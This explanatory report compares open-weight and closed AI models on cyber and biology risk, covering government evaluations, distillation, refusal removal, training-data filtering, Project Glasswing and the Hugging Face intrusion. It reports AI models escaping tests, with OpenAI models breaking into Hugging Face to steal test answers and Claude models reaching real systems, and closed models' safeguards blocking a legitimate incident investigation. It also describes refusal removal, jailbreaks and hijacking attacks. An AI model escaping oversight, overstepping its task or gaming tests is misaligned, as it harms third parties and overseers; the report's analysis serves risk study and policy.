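The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step.

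AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it has probably underrated them slightly. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI trusts the network result less than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, and a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long task.

The study's most important limitation is that it couldn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and both open models in the study matched closed ones from before those jumps.

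### The American tests, and lags outside cyber

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task 91% of the time. CAISI can then find when the best American models had a given score.

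CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave the model a cyber score similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. GLM-5.2 was further behind overall. Its combined score for cyber, software, science and mathematics was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

The overall figure doesn't show how much the gap varies between tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. The gap was even smaller on school competition mathematics. But on a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Scores on the science and mathematics tests are close to the maximum, so those tests can't separate good models from better ones. Public tests also leak into training data. Z.ai placed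 GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on software problems that no developer had seen.

Lags measured on well-known benchmarks therefore probably understate the real lag. This may partly explain why the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were only about three months behind on its general index. A year earlier, Epoch had put the lag at about a year.

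There is no comparable figure for biology, where people fear misuse most. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but it did not check whether the answers were right.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their main test, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed software and its fix and must build the most powerful attack it can. Partial attacks earn partial credit, and the top level requires running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

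K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76%. Those models reached the top level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it on none. On AISI's simulated network, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading American models to step 28.5.

K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models managed it six and seven times. One success in ten sounds like weak ability, but an attacker can try again. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

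1 − 0.9^*n*

If one run in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one success is about 65% for ten runs and 90% for 22. The calculation is generous to the attacker, since one in ten is a rough estimate and a real company might notice the failed attempts. If nobody is watching, the low success rate gives little protection because the attacker can keep trying.

### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights after a two-week delay. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the stages that follow initial training on text. Z.ai had let the model practise in controlled environments to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the company says the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected. In Z.ai's own results,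 reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them.

Anthropic then ran its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks without help, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do. Blanco (2026) gives their figures in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the hosting company Donweb. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

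On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In another trial, an expert worked with GLM-5.3 for a day but gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

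Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that open weights can add to cyber risk, so it helps that others have tested the model too. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier, according to Blanco. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

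Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code, and code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code helps a model spot a planted change, but not a flaw that was always there. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it inflates the scores of both open and closed models and probably distorts the lag between them less than the scores themselves.

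*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, gives GLM-5.3 a longer lag than CAISI's four months. Counting back from August 2026, CAISI's estimate puts the model level with those of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, while Barry's puts it level with those of January or February. The two estimates therefore disagree about whether open-weight models have caught up with the April jump. Anthropic's results suggest that they have in building exploits, but an index that combines several kinds of cyber test can still place the model earlier.

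| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Blanco | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
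| Epoch AI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the frontier, which had advanced by then. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% on ExploitBench in early July, and the leading American models averaged 76% in the joint test later that month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 roughly tied with Kimi K3, another open model, on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

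The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in time stays the same. If the frontier gains 400 points a year on a scale like CAISI's, a model six months behind is 200 points short, and the leader has about three times its odds of solving a task. If the frontier speeds up to 800 points a year, the same six months means 400 points and ten times the odds. A wider gap helps defenders who can use the leading models. But an attacker who only wants to break into a badly defended hospital has the ability to do it as soon as an open-weight model is good enough, however far ahead the leading models are by then.

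### Why others catch up

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Chips also came to provide more computation per dollar.

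In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects of rising compute efficiency. More developers can afford to train a model of any given ability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model with the compute it already has (the performance effect). The leading developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they can stay ahead even as models like last year's become cheap to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the largest developers would usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that governments should use the warning to prepare for those abilities to spread.

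The estimate by Ho and colleagues also gives a rough idea of how long catching up should take. If better methods are a follower's only help, then

lag = halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model once the compute needed to do so has halved log₂(10), or about 3.3, times. If each halving takes eight months, the lag is 27 months. Even if each took four, the lag would be about 13 months. The measured lags are much shorter, so followers must have other advantages. They may have more compute than outsiders assume. They also don't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, and knowing that something is possible helps them decide what to try.

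Developers can also improve a model by having it practice on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, which doesn't require a stronger model to copy from. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploit scores within about two months without training a new base model. A developer that starts from good published weights can do the same and skip the expensive early training.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, also helps followers catch up. If the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the follower gets worked solutions that might have taken a great deal of trial and error to discover. DeepSeek compared the two methods in its 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason step by step. It trained one copy of a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, by trial and error and another copy on R1's answers. On a hard mathematics exam, the first copy scored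 47%, the second 73% and R1 itself 80%.

Distillation works less well outside the subjects the questions covered. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested early copies of ChatGPT. Human judges liked the copies' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the copies had mostly picked up its confident style. On tasks that their training examples didn't cover, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The copies were small models, and later work such as DeepSeek's got much better results from distillation. A follower still needs a good base model, and it can't copy answers that the stronger model refuses to give.

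### How much did Moonshot copy?

Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder argues that K3's test results fit this. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so answers collected from Claude models would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

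The argument is weak evidence, because a company that copied no one and simply didn't train its model to build exploits would produce the same pattern. K3 also did better on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that exploit scores can rise quickly once a developer gives its model the right training, so K3's low score in July may only reflect what Moonshot had chosen to work on.

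Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under American export rules. Both charges could be true, but if Moonshot had those chips, they would explain some of K3's ability and leave less to attribute to distillation. That would be consistent with the doubts of Dean Ball, who questions the distillation charge even though his employer, OpenAI, would have reason to complain about copying.

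Z.ai has faced a similar suspicion. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond.

Distillation very probably helps followers, and DeepSeek's experiment shows that it can help a lot. How much it helped K3 is unknown. Finding out would require comparing records of what Moonshot's accounts asked with the data Moonshot trained on, and ideally retraining the model without the copied answers. If copying accounts for most of K3's ability, blocking distillation might lengthen the lag by many months, but if Moonshot had the chips and did most of the work itself, blocking it would add few.

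### What happens to safeguards on release

Developers protect closed models with defences such as monitoring and account bans, but these don't cover people who run published weights privately. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add its own defences, but customers who dislike them can switch to another host or rent chips and run the model themselves.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but in recent open-weight models those refusals were inconsistent from the start. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests about cyberattacks that CAISI sent it, but none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. Kimi K3's refusals did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network.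 Irregular's testers got no refusals from GLM-5.3.

Stronger refusals would not last either, because anyone with the weights can train them away. Anthropic's testers did this to GLM-5.3, and according to Blanco, their first attempt took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost around $4,400. Afterwards the model refused about 3% of one standard set of harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and 2% and 12% of two other sets. It lost almost none of its ability. Only one person has to pay the $4,400, since everyone else can download the altered copy. Anthropic says other developers had published such copies within days of the release.

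Removing a model's refusals is much cheaper than building the model because refusal training mostly affects when the model uses its knowledge and skills, and leaves them in place.

Fasano and colleagues also compared GLM-5.3 with their own company's models. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of the difference comes from access to the weights. The 100% result came from an altered copy of GLM-5.3's weights, and outsiders can't alter Claude's because they don't have them. As Blanco points out, the simulation ran no code, so it measured whether the model was willing to help, not whether the attack would have succeeded.

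Resistance to hijacking is one kind of protection that survives release. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and a model working as an agent follows them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model resisted new attacks better than other open-weight models, but less well than the American closed ones. Users have no reason to remove this resistance, because it protects them, while people who want to misuse a model will remove the refusals that protect everyone else.

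### Testing the worst case

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer who wants to know the risk of publishing a model has to test it without them. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 come only from the unaltered model, with its refusals in place.

OpenAI went further in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues describe how they acted as a well-resourced attacker and trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks. They then compared the result with other open and closed models.

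Even after this treatment, gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available, but overall it was not much of an advance on them. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish the model.

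The test was sensible, and other developers could copy it. It measures what a model can do for someone determined to misuse it, rather than whether the model will refuse, which matters little after release. But measuring a model's capabilities doesn't prevent misuse. Gpt-oss passed because it was not very capable. A model that could build exploits as well as GLM-5.3 would presumably fail a similar test, and its developer would then have to withhold the weights or publish them anyway.

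The result could also become outdated, because better methods of further training, or better tools to connect to the model, can make the same weights more dangerous later. Each new release also raises the baseline for the comparison with other open-weight models. And OpenAI tested its own product. Outside experts reviewed the method, but no rule requires the next developer to test as thoroughly.

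### Leaving the knowledge out

A more ambitious approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built an automatic filter that removed text about biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in other subjects. They then attacked the models by training them on the missing material. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after the main training had withstood. An attacker can quickly restore a suppressed behaviour, but has to teach missing knowledge from the beginning.

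This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can last for some time after a model's weights are published. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so the method helps most with knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. An attacker with more text and compute than the researchers used might get further. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a larger model may be able to reconstruct a missing fact from related ones.

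Filters also make mistakes. If a filter misses one dangerous document in a hundred, a large model might still learn a good deal from those that remain. Modular training is meant to address this. The developer steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into a separate part of the weights, which can be deleted before the rest is published. The developer could in principle keep the complete version for approved users. Cloud and colleagues introduced one such method in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

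Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved on it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tried to confine what it learned about biology to a removable part of the model. When some biology articles were mislabeled, their method removed more biology knowledge than filtering the training data did, for the same loss of other knowledge. Their model also needed about seven times as much further training to relearn biology as a model made to forget it by a standard method after training.

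That model had 254 million weights, about one eleven-thousandth as many as K3. Nobody has shown that the separation would hold in a frontier model, where subjects depend on one another far more. The test also used ordinary biology from Wikipedia as a stand-in for the specialised knowledge that worries people. Seven times a small cost may still be a small cost, so the result is better evidence of where the research is heading than of how much protection the separation would give today.

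Both approaches suit biology better than cyberattacks. The dangerous part of biology may be mostly particular facts and procedures, which a developer can leave out while keeping the rest. Breaking into a computer takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing software, which is what many people want an open-weight model for. A filter that removed enough to prevent cyberattacks would probably ruin the model for programming. Another difficulty is that practice after the base model was finished more than doubled GLM-5.3's exploit scores, and someone who downloads a filtered model could give it the same kind of practice.

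## Does wide release help defenders or attackers more?

Open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones within months, and anyone can then train away their refusals cheaply. Attackers therefore get roughly the same tools as defenders, with a delay. Supporters of open weights expect defenders to benefit more anyway, because there are more of them and they can prepare. Opponents answer that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Both attackers and defenders have now used capable models during real computer break-ins, so there is some evidence about cybersecurity, but there is much less about biology.

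### The case for many defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made one version of the optimistic case in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and the d can mean defensive, decentralised or differential. He argues that some technologies make it easier to protect people than to hurt them, and that a society that builds those first has less need for an authority to decide whom to trust. His examples include secure software, encryption, air filtration and better vaccines. He doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything, and in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he also wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency.

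Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to nonproliferation, add that a model often can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. An email asking someone to click a link looks much the same whether it is for marketing or phishing. They would put the defence in email filters and browsers, which can work whichever model wrote the message.

Open weights let more people look for flaws in software. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Organisations can also choose different models, so that a mistake in one doesn't expose everybody, but this benefit is smaller if thousands of them run copies of the same two or three models. Those organisations then share blind spots, and no developer can correct every copy quickly.

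Small organisations would probably have to buy a service from a company that runs the model for them, even though they are supposed to gain most from wide release because they could never afford a security team. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests models' cyber abilities and now runs a security start-up, told ChinaTalk that a regional hospital network may have one IT person plus another who has picked up some security. Free weights don't give those two people more time. The company selling the service could use either an open or a closed model.

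### One success is enough, up to a point

Suppose a hospital has 100 possible ways in and its staff close each one with 99% reliability. The chance that all of them are closed is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

so an attacker who can check them all will find an opening about 63% of the time. A model that checks quickly and never gets bored makes this worse for the hospital.

But getting in is seldom the whole job. The simulated company network in the British tests took 32 steps to conquer. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, and one alarm were enough to stop the attack, the chance of finishing unnoticed would be

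0.95^32 ≈ 19%

If they had a 10% chance, it would fall to about 3%. After the attacker gets inside, it's the defender who needs to succeed only once. Saxe thinks AI could help a lot at this stage, because even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people watching their networks, and models could follow up far more alarms.

Saxe thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far. Software companies can search their own code before they ship it, whereas most attackers still trick people into handing over access or use flaws that are already public. He founded a security company, so he has an interest in people buying AI defences, but he doesn't claim that everyone is benefiting. Big banks employ hundreds of security staff, while criminals often target organisations that have almost none. Wide release could therefore make Google safer and a small hospital less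 safe.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public and initially gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The project's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic (2026). In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

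Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

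Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. But the software's maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

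Many reports were recent, which explains some of the delay. Anthropic also thinks it missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But much open-source software depends on volunteers, who were already flooded with worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that own their code move faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

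The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it wouldn't document. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has since kept his own count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings in Anthropic's November figures with 217 marked as fixed, and calls the result "a staggering failure".

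That comparison is too harsh. The 37,966 are the model's candidates, and most have had no outside review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that reviewers had checked 6,376 and that Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 to maintainers. Maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws they haven't heard about, so the patch rate should be measured against the 5,087. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted 629 of those as patched by the end of November. That is 12%, against 4% if only 217 were fixed. Garrity found 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that credit Anthropic, about twice the 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed, so its count of fixes was probably well out of date.

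Even 12% is low, and some of Garrity's other figures are harder to explain away. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast range of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet judged the other nine. These results are a reason to doubt a dashboard that shows reviewers confirming 94% of findings.

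Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but the number would also be low if the project had succeeded, because a flaw that defenders find first and repair is less useful to attackers.

The count of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between early September and early November. If other honest researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can presumably find them too, and a reported flaw gets more dangerous the longer it goes unfixed. Anthropic has responded by cutting the time maintainers get before it publishes the details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline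 drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the likelihood of rediscovery as the reason. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but Anthropic could also end up publishing flaws before tired volunteers have got round to fixing them.

Glasswing is decent evidence that early access helps large organisations that can fix their own code, but weaker evidence for wide release. If repairs are the bottleneck, giving everyone a better way to find flaws gives attackers more options and maintainers a longer backlog, unless the same models also do most of the repairs. Z.ai itself apparently saw some value in a head start. Axios reports that selected security partners got controlled access to GLM-5.3, whose weights came out two weeks after the announcement.

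### How much can defenders fix before the weights arrive?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, asked in April how much people could fix with months of private access to Mythos, and what would never get fixed. His *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) estimated that an open-weight equivalent would take 6 to 18 months and be expensive to run. He guessed it would need about a hundred high-end chips costing $10,000 a day, which would put it out of reach of "every teenager connected to the internet". But GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits less than five months after the Glasswing launch. Saxe doesn't expect hardware to stop attackers for long either, because models of any given ability keep getting cheaper to run.

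A simple calculation gives a feel for what the delay is worth. Suppose defenders learn of a batch of flaws on the day a closed model appears and fix half of those remaining every three months. Then

share still open = 0.5^(months ÷ 3)

About 40% of the flaws are still unfixed after four months, and 25% after six. If there were 10,000 flaws to begin with, an open-weight model that arrived at four months instead of six would leave attackers about 4,000 to look for instead of 2,500.

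If an organisation depends on software containing ten of those flaws, each equally likely to be open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − share)^10.

| Months before the weights appear | Flaws still open | Chance that an organisation exposed to ten has at least one open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 99% |
| 6 | 25% | 94% |
| 12 | 6% | 48% |
| 24 | 0.4% | 4% |

Two more months of delay let defenders fix more than a third of the remaining flaws, but that barely helps this organisation. It needs a delay of at least a year or much faster repairs. If defenders fixed half the remaining flaws every month, only 6% would be left after four months.

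The three-month figure is invented, and the real pace for open-source software may be slower. If maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and learned of those flaws three months ago on average, fixing half would take about 16 months. At that rate, 84% would still be unpatched after four months. The true pace would be faster if maintainers had also made repairs without announcing them. But a patch only protects people who install it, and hospitals often run old equipment that staff are afraid to update.

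Publishing the weights could also speed up repairs, because it gives a strong model to defenders outside the vetted group. To compare the two effects, add up how long the average flaw stays open after attackers get the model:

average exposure = share open at release × months to fix half ÷ 0.69

Waiting until month six leaves the average flaw exposed to attackers for 0.25 × 3 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.1 months. Publishing at month four raises that to about 1.7 months. The earlier release would do no extra harm only if it cut the time to fix half the flaws from three months to about 1.9. That seems possible for a firm that lacks only a good model, but unlikely for volunteers who already have more reports than they can read.

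The flaws described above are a backlog that built up over decades. Once developers routinely search new code for flaws before they ship it, attackers with the same tools should find fewer. Anthropic and Saxe both expect defenders to end up better off than they were before AI. Even if they are right, the next few years could be bad, because the old flaws are now easy to find but slow to fix. For cybersecurity, the argument about open weights is therefore largely about timing.

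### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented case with AI on both sides is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their attack skills. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and, without being told to attack a real company, took them from its production database.

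Hugging Face relied largely on AI to defend itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable as the closed models whose safeguards then blocked the investigation. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the attack records, which contained stolen passwords and other secrets, stayed inside the company.

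Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fewer refusals. If Hugging Face had been a member before the incident, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would still have had to send its secrets to an outside provider, possibly the same firm whose models were attacking it.

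The incident is strong evidence that defenders benefit from having some good open-weight model, but weaker evidence on whether developers should publish the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier in attack skills, yet it was good enough to sort through 17,000 events. Reading records after a break-in may be easier than carrying one out. If defensive work in general is easier than attacking, defenders could get much of the benefit from open models that lag well behind the frontier.

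Models from Anthropic, another closed developer, have escaped from tests as OpenAI's have. Anthropic's *Security* page lists three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test and got into real systems. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lessons from the hacks* that such episodes strengthen the case for strong open models, because laboratories in a hurry don't watch their own models closely enough and outsiders can study only what they can download. He still calls an open release a "one-way door".

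### What can the silence about GLM-5.3 show?

Nobody appears to have publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the three months after Z.ai published its weights. This is some evidence against earlier predictions of a wave of attacks, but how strong it is depends on whether the public would find out if the model had been used in one.

Hugging Face is a technical company with good security staff, but it couldn't tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If a criminal runs GLM-5.3 privately, there is no provider that could report it, and victims often keep quiet about break-ins. Saxe points out that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, and he wants a new organisation to estimate it from indirect signs.

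Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are already using GLM-5.3 in serious attacks, and that if they are, there is a 20% chance of a public link within three months. The silence should then lower the estimate to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

If the chance of a public link were 90%, the estimate would drop to about 9%. The absence of a public link is therefore good evidence against attacks that everyone would notice and investigators would trace, such as a shutdown of many hospitals at once, but poor evidence about ordinary extortion.

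Many of the known cases involve closed models, partly because their developers can monitor how they are used. Anthropic publishes reports on people it has caught misusing Claude, but nobody can monitor private copies of GLM to produce similar reports. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case exposed by the attacker's carelessness. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and investigators obtained his working files, which included his CV. The two models flagged his requests only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past those flags by claiming to have permission.

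The case shows that a model can make a fairly unskilled person dangerous, which is what opponents of open weights fear. But this man managed with closed models, so open weights add less risk than they would if he had needed them. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with a small model on his own computer, and that governments should concentrate on making systems harder to break into. Still, the developer of a closed model can ban a man like this once somebody reports him.

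In August, Axios reported that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents, according to researchers at the security firm Dream. This is the closest thing to an example of an attack with open tools, but it came before GLM-5.3's weights were released. "Open-source agent" may also mean only the program that gives a model its tools, which could run any model, open or closed. In June, Axios also reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2, which shows only that they were interested.

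Saxe suspects that criminals are just slow to adopt AI. A ransomware gang is a business, and he sees no reason why it should adopt AI faster than a consulting firm does. If he is right, we can't infer much about the next three years from three quiet months.

### Biology has no patch

A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to a billion devices within days, but protecting people against a new disease takes far longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised thoroughly tested vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast, and most people still waited months more for a dose. HIV has no vaccine after four decades. If an open-weight model follows a closed one by four to seven months, defenders can't count on having a countermeasure ready in that time, and before an attack they may not even know which disease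 to prepare for.

Dario Amodei argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a disease spreads by itself, while testing, treatment and vaccination require people to organise on a huge scale. At present, he adds, someone who can make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, while the people most eager to kill strangers usually lack the skill. He worries that a model could give them that skill by "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist". *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes this passage and complains that the defences Amodei proposes, such as filtering answers and banning dangerous users, work only while the developer holds the weights.

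Some defences work against many diseases at once and don't depend on knowing the disease in advance. Buterin's air filters are one example. Another is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check what they are asked to make and who is asking. But somebody has to build, buy and install these defences, and downloading a model does little to speed that up.

### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

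In written tests, AI models seem able to help people develop biological weapons. OpenAI's o3, a closed model from 2025, did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*. In a trial that Anthropic ran, people with access to Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic responded by adding stronger safeguards to the model. The participants only had to write plans, though, not make anything.

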